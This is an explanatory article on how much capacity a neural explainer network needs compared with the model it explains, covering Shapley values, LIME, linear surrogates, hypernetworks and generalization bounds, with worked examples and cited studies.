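# How expressive an explainer network must be compared with the model it explains

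## What an explainer network is and why nothing settles its architecture

An explainer network is a neural network that learns to produce explanations of another model, called the target model or black box. The target model is already trained, its weights are fixed, and people want to know why it produces its outputs. The explainer's output is the explanation, which may be a score for each input feature, a small model, a handful of underlying factors or a sentence in English.

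*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses one network, the explainer, to explain another, the target model. The target model is an image classifier that assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a photograph into square patches and processes them together. The explainer receives the same photograph and the index of a class, and returns a heatmap with one number per pixel, high where the pixel matters to the classifier's score for that class. For a picture that the classifier labelled "impala", the heatmap was bright on the animals' heads. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the target model computes. A heatmap that highlights the heads can look sensible to a person and still be unfaithful, for instance if the classifier was responding to the grass.

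One can explain the classifier's output without a second network by covering up parts of the photograph, running the classifier on each altered copy and recording how the output changes. But according to *Learning to Explain* (2018), LIME and Kernel SHAP, two popular methods of this sort, need thousands of runs of the target model for every input, whereas a trained explainer needs one run of its own. An explainer of this kind is amortized, meaning that most of the computation happens in training and each later explanation requires little.

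How much time an explainer saves depends on the method it replaces. The heatmap explainer of Schinagl and colleagues took 0.016 seconds per map, against 13.6 seconds for a method that searches for the best map separately for each image. Training took about 4.5 hours, so the explainer saved time overall after roughly 1,200 maps. Compared with a faster method that took 0.86 seconds per map, it needed about 19,000. These figures measure elapsed time. Training used four graphics cards and the per-map timings used one, so the break-even point in card-hours comes several times later. Training an explainer therefore makes sense for people with many predictions to explain, but this doesn't determine how large the explainer should be.

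### Masks and Shapley values

Much of the work on explainers concerns two forms of explanation. A mask gives each part of the input a score or a keep-or-drop choice. The heatmap above is a mask with scores, and keeping only its top-ranked pixels turns it into a keep-or-drop mask. The usual test of a mask is to act on it. In the deletion test, one replaces the $k$ highest-ranked of the $N$ pixels with a blank, for every $k$ from 1 to $N$, and averages the probability that the target model $f$ still gives to the class $t$:

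$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(\text{image without its top } k \text{ pixels}\big)_t$$

A low value is good, since removing pixels that matter should make the probability collapse early. The insertion test instead adds the top pixels to a blank image, and a high value is good.

A Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution to the output over all orders of adding the features. Suppose a photograph has two regions, a dog's head and its collar, and the classifier's probability for "German shepherd" is 0.10 with both regions blank, 0.60 with the head alone, 0.20 with the collar alone and 0.90 with both. If we add the head first, it contributes 0.50 and the collar then contributes 0.30. If we add the collar first, it contributes 0.10 and the head then contributes 0.70. The head's Shapley value is therefore 0.60, the average of 0.50 and 0.70, and the collar's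 is 0.20, the average of 0.30 and 0.10. The two values sum to 0.80, which is the difference between the probability with both regions present (0.90) and with both blank (0.10).

For $n$ features, with $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives the general formula:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

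The sum runs over every set of features that leaves out feature $i$. Two features have four subsets, while the 196 patches of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph cut into 16-by-16 squares have about $10^{59}$. Defining $v$ also requires deciding how to represent an absent feature. The usual method is to fill the gap with values drawn from other data and average the result.

### A different function from the target's

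A model's size is poor evidence of how powerful a network must be to explain it, because the two networks compute different functions. A classifier maps an input to a label, so its size is evidence of how hard the labels are to compute. *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2020) defines an explaining function as one that takes both the input and the model's output and returns an explanation.

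Explanations can be far easier to compute than the predictions they explain. For example, a very deep classifier might learn to respond only to the top left corner of each picture. The correct mask would then be the same for every input, and an explainer could store it as a constant.

Explanations can also be far harder to compute than the model's predictions, and this has been proved for Shapley values. Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier in use, since it only converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Yet *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that computing its exact Shapley values is #P-hard even when the features are independent. (#P is a class of problems about counting solutions, and its hard problems are considered at least as difficult as NP-hard ones.) This hardness result does not extend to linear regression or decision trees,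 but it does extend to neural networks with sigmoid units. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) also proves hardness for networks with binary weights and a single hidden layer. So a model may predict quickly even though no known algorithm can compute its explanations in reasonable time.

This result implies that an explainer as large as its target may still be too small. A good Shapley explainer does not necessarily have to be enormous, though, because the result concerns exact values in the worst case, while a trained explainer only approximates those values, and only on inputs like its training inputs.

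By contrast, there is a known limit on the computation needed for the input gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input number changes by a tiny amount. People use this gradient as a heatmap too. It can be computed with reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks. This procedure runs the model forward, stores the intermediate results, and then works back from the output, multiplying local rates of change. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, one such pass forward and back gives all 150,528 numbers in the gradient, whereas changing each input slightly in turn would take 150,529 runs of the model. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the computation at less than 6 times that of running the model once, and typically 2 to 3 times; *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at often 4 to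 5 times. The procedure also needs extra memory, which in the worst case grows with the number of operations in the model.

There is an upper bound on how large an explainer must be to produce input gradients. A network that held the target's weights and ran them forward and backward would produce the gradients exactly, using a small multiple of the target's own compute. But people often want a different explanation. Input gradients of deep networks tend to look scattered and noisy, which *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) attributes to the network's architecture. Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes, not of large ones such as removing the dog's head. There is no comparable upper bound for masks or Shapley values in general.

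### No reliable score for comparing candidates

Theory rarely determines the architecture of ordinary predictors either, so practitioners try several and keep the best. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), for example, used a grid search over 25 combinations of one to five layers and 100 to 500 units per layer, and selected the network with the lowest validation loss, which is the error on examples held back from training. This method works because those examples come with correct labels.

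Explanations seldom come with correct answers to check them against. For example, no set of photographs labels each pixel with its true importance to a given classifier. Camburu (2020) also points out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that a prediction often has more than one true explanation in terms of input features, and that two widespread families of methods aim at different ones. Suppose a model calls a film review positive whenever it contains "good" or "great", and a review contains both. A mask that keeps only "good" correctly shows what suffices for the prediction, and so does a mask that keeps only "great". Shapley values would split the credit evenly between the two words. An explainer that gave one of these answers would score poorly on a validation set that recorded another.

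One workaround is to compute target explanations in advance. For a text classifier, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an explainer built on the language model BERT that learns to match Shapley values estimated by a slow sampling method. This provides a validation loss, so one could run a grid search over architectures. But the loss measures agreement with the sampling method, which was chosen because its scores were the most stable among those compared, and stable scores can still be wrong. A larger explainer might fit the estimates more closely, including their errors.

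Other explainers learn without reference answers, from the target's responses to masked inputs, and their training loss is an even less reliable guide. Schinagl and colleagues trained their explainer on smoothed versions of the deletion and insertion scores, and they describe both scores as proxies that change with the choice of blank image. They compared it with a slower method that works image by image and also aims at deletion and insertion. The two tied on insertion at 0.611, but their maps performed very differently on a second test, which used each map to fade out the regions it scored as unimportant. The probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 49 percent with the slower method's maps and 16 percent with the explainer's.

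Worse, an explainer working pixel by pixel could lower its loss by finding fine-grained patterns that exploit weaknesses in the target, without locating anything the target normally relies on. To guard against this, the researchers scored whole regions of the picture during training, varied the grid at random and penalised isolated bright pixels. These precautions are sensible, but a bigger explainer might still reach a lower loss either because it explains better or because it exploits the target's weaknesses better.

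### What the target's own architecture suggests

Copying the target's architecture is often impossible, because the owner of a commercial model may only let outsiders send inputs and receive outputs. Where the architecture is public, it offers some guidance on how the explainer should process its input, but it doesn't settle the explainer's depth or width. If the target splits photographs into patches, an explainer that does the same is a natural start, while a network designed for pictures would be a poor choice for explaining a text classifier.

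In *Learning to Explain* (2023), an explainer for a vision transformer started as a clone of the target's trained backbone (the main body of the network, without its final layers), which let it learn from as few as 1,000 pictures, one per class. According to the same paper, the two architectures need not match. Schinagl and colleagues gave their explainer a backbone one size larger than the target's, and used the same design to explain a convolutional network, which processes images quite differently. Both the clone and the larger explainer produced usable maps, so success with either is little evidence of what size an explainer needs to be.

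In early work on this question, *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yang and Wu, 2019) attached what it called an explainer network to the middle layers of a trained image classifier. The explainer's encoder had two tracks. In one, a special loss pushed each filter to respond to a single object part, such as a bird's head. The other caught textures and whatever else remained. A decoder then rebuilt the classifier's later layers from the sum of the two tracks, to check that little information had been lost. A learned weight $p$ measured how much of the signal passed through the object-part track.

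They used one explainer structure for all four classifiers they studied and said that readers could change the number of layers for their own applications. On a dataset of bird photographs, $p$ was 0.58 for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 0.96 for the deeper VGG-16. The natural reading is that VGG-16 organises its features around object parts more than AlexNet does, but this particular explainer may also have suited VGG-16 better. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the explainer's structure was fixed, and the training loss rewarded a large $p$ in any case.

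### Too weak or too complex

Designers of explainers have little guidance in choosing capacity, which is the range of functions that an architecture can represent at a given size, as set by its depth and width. An explainer with too little capacity can't reproduce the explanations however long it trains, and it will miss things the target model does. Extra capacity slows training and may lead the explainer to overfit, which means that it fits accidents or noise in its training examples and so makes larger errors on new inputs. The explainer may even learn to solve the classification task itself and present its answer as an explanation.

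A short appendix to *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy et al., 2020) appears to contain the earliest explicit statement that increasing or decreasing an explainer's capacity has drawbacks either way, and it treats the choice as a practical decision.

Older remarks address related but different questions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that an explanation that captured a black box completely could replace it. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that people can absorb only so much, so explanations of a fixed form must compress more and lose more detail as models grow. The most detailed explanation would be a complete record of every computation the network performs on an input, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) classes as valid but highly complex.

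All of these claims are about the size of the explanation, not the size of the explainer. A network with a billion parameters can output a mask of ten words, and a reader can understand the mask without looking at the network. The two sizes coincide only when the explanation is itself a model, such as a short list of rules meant to imitate the target. For this case, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) reported in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that some researchers measure complexity by tree depth or by the number of rules. They also defined fidelity as how accurately such a model imitates the black box's outputs. High fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because two models can agree on their outputs while relying on different features.

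Large networks do not automatically overfit. Guidotti and colleagues cite a finding that standard image networks can fit completely random labels, so they are able to memorise. But *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) cites work in which networks larger than their task required performed much like simpler ones.

### Three meanings of "as expressive as"

Part of the confusion is verbal. To say that an explainer is as expressive as its target can mean that it can represent at least the same class of functions. This is the strict sense, and theory has something to say about it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) bounds the complexity $K(g)$, the length of the shortest complete description, of a network $g$ that approximates a function of $d$ inputs to within an error $\delta$:

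$$K(g) = O\!\left(\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^{d}\log p + d\log d\right)$$

Here $L$ limits how steeply the function can change, and $p$ is the numerical precision of the weights. With $L/\delta = 10$, the main factor is 100 for two inputs and ten billion for ten inputs. For a photograph, the exponent would be 150,528. The bound covers every function of the given steepness, including contrived ones, and real explanations are presumably much more regular than those. It guarantees that some network is large enough but doesn't help in choosing one.

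More often people mean parameter count, which is easy to look up but only a rough proxy for expressiveness. Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. It is also not always clear which parameters to count. Schinagl and colleagues built their explainer on a large, frozen backbone from another project and trained only the layers on top and a table of class codes, so it could fairly be called large or small.

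The third meaning is general capability, which covers how many different tasks a model can do and how much it has learned about the world. This matters most when the explainer is a language model, but it also matters for heatmaps. A backbone trained on other images may well be able to separate animals from backgrounds before it is trained to explain the target. When the heatmap follows the outline of the impala, some of that precision may come from what the explainer already learned about animals rather than from anything the target computes.

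### What the explainer receives

Capacity also means little unless we know the explainer's access, which is the information it receives when it produces an explanation. Nearly all explainers draw on the target in some way during training, but at minimum an explainer receives only the input when it explains. The explainer in the 2018 *Learning to Explain*, for example, produces feature scores from a text or an image, with no further information about the target.

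An explainer may also receive the target's outputs. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a time-series explainer whose inputs include a profile of how much the target's output changes when each stretch of the signal is blanked out. Computing that profile requires running the target repeatedly, which made the fast explainer about five times slower.

An explainer with the deepest access reads the target's hidden activations, as the network of Zhang and colleagues did. Very simple explainers can then work well, because the target has already done the difficult processing. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses a linear estimator, little more than a weighted sum, to turn a vision-language model's attention patterns (the weights with which it combines parts of its input) into importance scores for image regions. A weighted sum of raw pixels would be very unlikely to do the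 same job. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses a similar method for generated text, with one set of coefficients learned from many examples. However, an explainer with rich activations and spare capacity may extract information that the target never uses. The same concern applies to probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from hidden activations.

Lack of access to the classifier, however, sets a limit that no amount of capacity removes. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and briefly retrained their classifier until it recognised sunglasses with circles every time. The explainer, trained on the original classifier, went on highlighting the ordinary features of sunglasses, because it returns the same map for the same picture and class, whichever classifier is in use. The heatmap moved towards the circle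 only when the researchers adjusted the explainer for a few steps, using gradients from the altered classifier.

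## Linear surrogates: explainers chosen to be weaker than the model

A surrogate is a model trained to imitate the target model. People often choose one far simpler than the target so that they can read the surrogate itself as the explanation. A linear surrogate predicts with a weighted sum of the input features, so its weights show which features push the output up and which push it down. Its size depends on how many features a reader is willing to work through, not on the target. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably understand it, even if every weight is visible.

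A short weighted sum can't match a deep network on all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) therefore fits a new linear surrogate for each prediction, which is meant to match the network only near that prediction's input.

### How LIME explains one prediction

Suppose a classifier has called a film review positive. LIME represents the review as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. It then makes thousands of altered copies, each of which keeps a random selection of the words, and runs the classifier on every copy to get a probability. Copies that resemble the original review count for more. If $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original $x$ and a copy $z$, the copy's weight is

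$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance $2\sigma$ has a weight of 0.02. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the recorded probabilities, using only a few words. The procedure for a photograph is the same, except that patches of similar pixels replace the words and LIME greys out the missing patches.

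The fit minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\min_{g \in G}\;\Big[\,\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 \;+\; \Omega(g)\,\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the target, $G$ is the family of allowed surrogates and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that describes the copy $z$. The first term measures how unfaithful the surrogate $g$ is near $x$, and the second, $\Omega$, measures how complex it is. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\Omega$ to zero for surrogates with at most $K$ features and to infinity for all others. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero. It then refits the weights of the chosen features by least squares.

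Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important features they already knew. These were logistic regressions and decision trees for product reviews, trained to use at most 10 words for any prediction. LIME, also limited to 10 words, recovered over 90 percent of the important ones on average. The models were about as simple as the explanations, so this result is weak evidence about deep networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that the local linear model can differ greatly from a deep network, and also objects to the computation needed to fit a new one for every image. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier.

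They also described two ways LIME can fail. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express the reason, because the tone is in every patch. And if the target is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. Measuring the surrogate's error on the altered copies can detect the second problem, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested using this error to choose between several families of surrogate. The surrogate's expressiveness would then depend partly on the target, but they left this to future work.

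A crude surrogate may still be enough to reveal a simple fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. After seeing ten of its predictions, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. When they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from seeing the photographs a second time.

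### A formal definition and a test on recipes

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, turn LIME's two terms into two separate conditions. They call a model $T$ from a class $\mathcal{T}$ an approximation of the target $f$ on a region $A$ if its error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best error that the class can achieve:

$$L(T,f,A) \;\le\; \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T',f,A) + \varepsilon$$

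An explanation is an approximation whose complexity $\Omega(T)$ is also at most some threshold $\kappa$. It is global if $A$ covers all the inputs relevant to the task, and local if $A$ is a ball around one input. Because this definition only compares $T$ with other members of its own class, the best-fitting member qualifies even if the whole class fits badly.

The models being explained were small neural networks, each trained on one person's tastes. Given two Italian recipes, a network predicted either which one the person would prefer or that the preference was uncertain. The surrogates were sets of at most five logical rules, which a program called ILASP learned from the network's outputs. A rule might favour recipes that contain vegetables or penalise stewing. Each rule raises or lowers a recipe's total penalty, often in proportion to one feature, so these rule sets closely resemble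 sparse linear models.

Used as global explanations, the rule sets matched the networks on 65 to 74 percent of pairs. For local explanations, the researchers added random noise to the pair being explained and learned rules from the network's answers to the altered pairs. The table gives the results with 105 altered pairs per explanation.

| Size of the noise | Agreement with the network | Average number of rules |
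|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 2.57 |
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 1.43 |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 98.1% | 1.00 |

The results in the bottom rows are less impressive than they look. Fossemò and colleagues scored each local rule set only on the single pair it was meant to explain. When the noise is tiny, the network may give the same answer to over 90 percent of the altered pairs, so one rule that produces this answer is enough to score well. They also left out the 5 to 10 percent of cases in which ILASP returned no rules. In a separate check, they compared the rules with tastes the participants had reported in a survey. Agreement was highest, at 64 percent, with a noise of 0.1, and fell to 58 percent at 0.001.

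The researchers also raised the surrogate's limit from one rule to five in the global setting. Agreement with the network rose by about 11 to 13 percent, while precision and recall, measured against the network's answers, generally fell by 2 to 9 percent. Running time grew exponentially, so even a surrogate small enough to read easily may be slow to find. With a limit of five rules, learning a global rule set from 190 pairs took about six hours without compressing the features, although the network had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

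### A product that no linear surrogate captures

The function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, with each input either 1 or −1, shows how badly a linear surrogate can fail. The output is 1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. A linear surrogate has the form $b + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$, and its average squared error over the four possible inputs is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{x}\big(x_1x_2 - b - a_1x_1 - a_2x_2\big)^2 = 1 + b^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2$$

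The cross terms vanish because $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ each average to zero over the four inputs, so the error is smallest when $b$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are all zero. The best linear surrogate therefore always outputs 0 and gives no weight to either input, although changing either one always flips the model's output. It still meets the formal definition of Fossemò and colleagues, since no linear model has a smaller error and none is simpler.

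A linear surrogate can fit better locally. Around the input (1, 1), we can ignore the opposite corner (−1, −1), and the surrogate $-1 + x_1 + x_2$ then fits the other three points exactly. But it predicts −3 at the ignored corner, where the true output is 1, so a surrogate fitted around that corner needs different weights.

We can also drop the constant and make the weights a function of the input, $w(x) = (x_2/2,\; x_1/2)$. Multiplying each weight by its input and adding the results, which is a dot product, gives $x_1x_2/2 + x_1x_2/2 = x_1x_2$. This is exact for all four inputs:

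| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $w(x)$ | Contributions $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ | $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (½, ½) | ½ + ½ | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | (−½, ½) | −½ − ½ | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | (½, −½) | −½ − ½ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−½, −½) | ½ + ½ | 1 |

Each input gets half the credit, which is reasonable for a function that treats them alike. The explainer produces these weights just by swapping the two inputs and halving them. This operation is linear, yet the explainer reproduces a function that no linear surrogate can.

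### What the readout leaves to the explainer

This works because of the readout, the step that turns an explanation back into a prediction. Here the readout is the dot product of the weights with the input, which performs the multiplication that a linear model lacks.

The same reasoning applies to any explainer $e$ and readout $r$ that reproduce the target on every input, so that

$$r(e(x)) = f(x)$$

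Running the explainer and then the readout computes $f$. If computing $f$ takes at least $s$ operations and the readout takes $t$, the explainer must take at least $s - t$, because otherwise the two together would compute $f$ in fewer than $s$. The argument still holds if the readout also receives $x$, as the dot product does. If the explainer and readout only approximate $f$, $s$ is the minimum number of operations needed to approximate $f$ equally well.

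A weaker readout leaves more computation to the explainer. If the readout only adds up feature scores, an explainer that reproduces $x_1x_2$ and splits the credit equally must output $x_1x_2/2$ for each of the two features, so it has to do the multiplication itself. Networks trained to output Shapley values have a similar task, because these values sum to the prediction minus a constant.

The explainer need not be as large as the target, because $s$ is a property of the function, which the target may compute inefficiently. For example, if a network with a billion parameters has only learned to multiply two numbers, an explainer with a dot-product readout just needs to swap the two inputs and halve them.

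The argument also depends on the explainer receiving only the input. An explainer that also receives $f(x)$ can copy it into the explanation, and one that reads hidden activations can reuse what the target has already computed. LIME has the target's output for every altered copy of the input, so it can find suitable weights for a very complex function even though the surrogate it returns is a short weighted sum.

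The argument also has little bearing on masks when the target model itself makes the prediction from the masked input, because a mask that keeps everything is trivial to produce and reproduces the original prediction perfectly. If the explanation doesn't have to reproduce the prediction, there is no such minimum on the explainer's expressiveness.

Even where it applies, $s - t$ is only a lower bound, and exact Shapley values for logistic regression need far more than that.

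### Weights that are exact and empty

An explainer can also reproduce every prediction and explain nothing. For any function $f$ of two inputs, consider the weights

$$w(x) = \left(\frac{f(x)}{x_1},\; 0\right)$$

wherever $x_1$ is not zero. The dot product with the input is $f(x)$, so the readout is exact. But the explainer has simply computed the answer and divided it by $x_1$. All the credit goes to the first input, whatever the function does.

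Suppose $f(x) = x_2$, so the first input has no effect. The weights $(0, 1)$ are a faithful explanation. The formula gives $(x_2/x_1,\, 0)$, which attributes the entire output to the first input. Both explanations pass the test $w(x)\cdot x = f(x)$.

The test is too easy because it imposes one equation on several unknowns. With a thousand features, the explainer chooses a thousand weights, and only the weighted sum of the features has to match the model's output. More capacity makes the equation easier to satisfy but gives the explainer no reason to prefer informative weights. That reason has to come from a restriction on how the weights may vary from one input to the next. The faithful weights (0, 1) are the same everywhere, while the weight $x_2/x_1$ changes sign whenever either input does.

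### Networks that write linear models

Several architectures use a deep network to generate a small linear model for each input. The network can be as expressive as necessary while the explanation stays simple, whereas LIME's surrogate serves as both explainer and explanation. In most of this work, the network also makes the prediction by applying the linear model, so there is no separate black box. Such a network would be an explainer in the usual sense if it were trained on a black box's outputs instead of the true labels.

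Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, divide the input into a context and a set of attributes that people can understand. One of their tasks is to classify households as poor or not poor from a satellite image and survey answers. A network called the encoder reads the image and outputs weights, and a linear model with these weights makes the prediction from the survey answers. The encoder can write one linear model for urban areas and another for rural ones. If $c$ is the context, $a$ the attributes and $\phi$ the encoder, the prediction for each class comes from

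$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(\phi(c)^{\top}a\big)$$

where softmax converts scores into probabilities.

The split can make the weights more informative. In the product example, let $x_2$ be the context and $x_1$ the only attribute. The weight on $x_1$ is then $x_2$, which shows that $x_1$ raises the output in one context and lowers it in the other. Without the split, the weights on $(x_1, x_2)$ would be $(x_2, 0)$, and the zero wrongly suggests that $x_2$ is irrelevant.

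If the context contains enough information to make the prediction and the linear model includes a constant term, an unrestricted encoder can still put the answer in the constant and leave the attributes unused. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also warn that such an encoder might produce unstable, overfitted local models. In a constrained version, the encoder can only mix linear models from a shared dictionary, $\phi(c) = \alpha(c)^{\top}D$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $\alpha(c)$ gives the proportions. A small dictionary prevents the encoder from producing an unrelated set of weights for every input, but it may lack a model that some inputs need.

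Self-explaining neural networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, restrict the weights with a gradient penalty. These networks also predict with a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input, although the sum may run over learned concepts instead of raw features. In the simplest case, where it runs over the features themselves, training adds a penalty proportional to

$$\big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - w(x) \big\rVert$$

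Here $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each input feature. If $w(x)$ were constant near $x$, the gradient would equal $w(x)$. The penalty is therefore small when the weights describe the network's behavior near the input as well as at it.

For $f(x) = x_2$, the gradient is (0, 1) everywhere. The faithful weights (0, 1) have zero penalty, while the empty weights $(x_2/x_1, 0)$ have a squared penalty of 2 at every input whose entries are all 1 or −1. The penalty therefore distinguishes two explanations that give the same dot product with the input.

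The gradient of $x_1x_2$, extended to all real numbers, is $(x_2, x_1)$. When each input is 1 or −1, the equal-credit weights $(x_2/2, x_1/2)$ have a squared penalty of ½, compared with 1 for the one-sided weights $(x_2, 0)$. But the equal-credit weights are still only half the true slopes. At (1, 1), raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, whereas a weight of ½ would predict 0.05. Reducing the penalty to zero would require the weights $(x_2, x_1)$, but their dot product with the input is $2x_1x_2$, twice the correct output. Without an intercept that also varies with the input, the network must compromise between correct predictions and weights that match its slopes. A strong penalty therefore reduces the range of functions the network can represent, however large the network is.

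Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, presented a simpler design at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They use a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another network, to write a linear model in the original features. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the total absolute size of the weights:

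$$\min_\theta \sum_{n} \mathcal{L}\big(y_n,\; f(x_n; w(x_n;\theta))\big) + \lambda \lVert w(x_n;\theta)\rVert_1$$

where $\theta$ stands for the hypernetwork's own parameters, $y_n$ is the correct answer for input $x_n$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty does not rule out empty weights. Leaving the constant term aside, the penalty for producing a given output is lowest when all the weight is on whichever feature has the largest magnitude in that input, regardless of how the function uses that feature. In the example $f(x) = x_2$, with inputs of 1 and −1, the faithful and the empty weights both have a total absolute size of 1, so their penalties are equal.

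Using one network to generate the weights for all inputs presumably prevents this in practice, because the network tends to generate similar weights for similar inputs. Kadra and colleagues tested this by applying the linear model generated for each data point to that point's nearest neighbours from every class. Accuracy was 84 percent with 10 neighbours and 77 percent with 200. The linear models were therefore useful beyond the points they were generated for, though the test compared their predictions with the true labels, not with the network's own predictions.

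Across 35 classification datasets, Kadra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between their hypernetwork, which writes a linear model for each input, and an ordinary network with the same architecture and capacity. The hypernetwork was significantly more accurate than logistic regression, which uses one linear model for all inputs. These results fit the recovery argument. The hypernetwork receives only the input, and its readout is little more than a dot product, so the hypernetwork needs almost all the complexity of the function they compute together. The researchers didn't report how much smaller the hypernetwork could have been.

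The quality of the explanations depended on the data. Kadra and colleagues compared their hypernetwork on three synthetic datasets with LIME and Kernel SHAP, both applied to a separate network with the same backbone. The table shows one of their faithfulness scores, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Hypernetwork | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.987 | 0.882 | 0.981 |
| Piecewise | 0.841 | 0.929 | 0.990 |
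| Non-linear | 0.621 | 0.796 | 0.970 |

The hypernetwork scored highest on the linear data and lowest on the other two datasets. On infidelity, another measure, it tied for best on the linear data and was best on the other two, so the ranking depends on the measure. Still, a deep network with enough capacity to predict well did not necessarily produce the most faithful linear models.

### Neighbourhood size and generalization

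A local surrogate is most useful when it also predicts the target's output at nearby inputs. Whether it does depends partly on the fitting method. LIME can generate any number of altered copies of an input and get the target's output for each, so with enough copies it need not overfit. Two later methods, MAPLE and RL-LIM, instead reuse one fixed set of real examples for every explanation and give more weight to those near the input. If few examples lie nearby, the surrogate may fit them closely but predict poorly at other nearby inputs.

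Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, proved a bound on this error. Their measure picks a realistic input $x$, picks a point $x'$ near it, and checks how well the surrogate made for $x'$ predicts the target at $x$:

$$\text{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\big]$$

MNF stands for mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, but it is an error, so lower is better. It tests a surrogate away from the point where it was made, and empty weights can easily fail there. For a sample of $m$ examples, the bound is, with high probability,

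$$\text{MNF on new inputs} \;\le\; \text{MNF on the sample} + O\big(\rho_S\, \hat{\mathcal{R}}_S \ln m\big)$$

The term $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_S$ measures how well the surrogate family can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The factor $\rho_S$ measures how little the neighbourhoods of different examples overlap. It is 1 when the neighbourhoods are all identical and $\sqrt{m}$ when they are completely separate.

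Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the last term with 10,000 examples is 0.01 if the neighbourhoods coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. In a simple setting that Li and colleagues analyse, neighbourhoods that each contain 1 percent of the data give $\rho_S = 10$ and a last term of 0.1. In the worst case, $\rho_S$ grows fast enough to cancel the benefit of more data.

Neighbourhood size therefore has opposite effects on the two terms. Smaller neighbourhoods make the surrogates more accurate on the sample, and the error is trivially zero if each neighbourhood is a single point. But each surrogate also depends on fewer examples, which weakens the guarantee for new inputs. Larger neighbourhoods strengthen the guarantee, but a linear model may no longer fit.

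Li and colleagues checked this on neural networks trained on several standard regression datasets. As they widened the neighbourhoods, the error on the sample rose steadily, while the error on new examples fell over part of the range. In most cases the gap between the two narrowed, as the bound predicts. At some intermediate widths, $\rho_S$ grew only as about $m^{0.2}$, well below the worst case of $m^{0.5}$, without a sharp rise in error.

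*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) gives another generalization bound for local linear explanations, which assumes that the target's output varies only by a limited amount within each neighbourhood. The best linear surrogate's average squared error can't exceed the variance of the output there, because a constant equal to the average output has an error equal to that variance. In the product example, taken over all four inputs, the variance and the best linear surrogate's error are both 1, so the surrogate's weights don't reduce the error below that of the constant.

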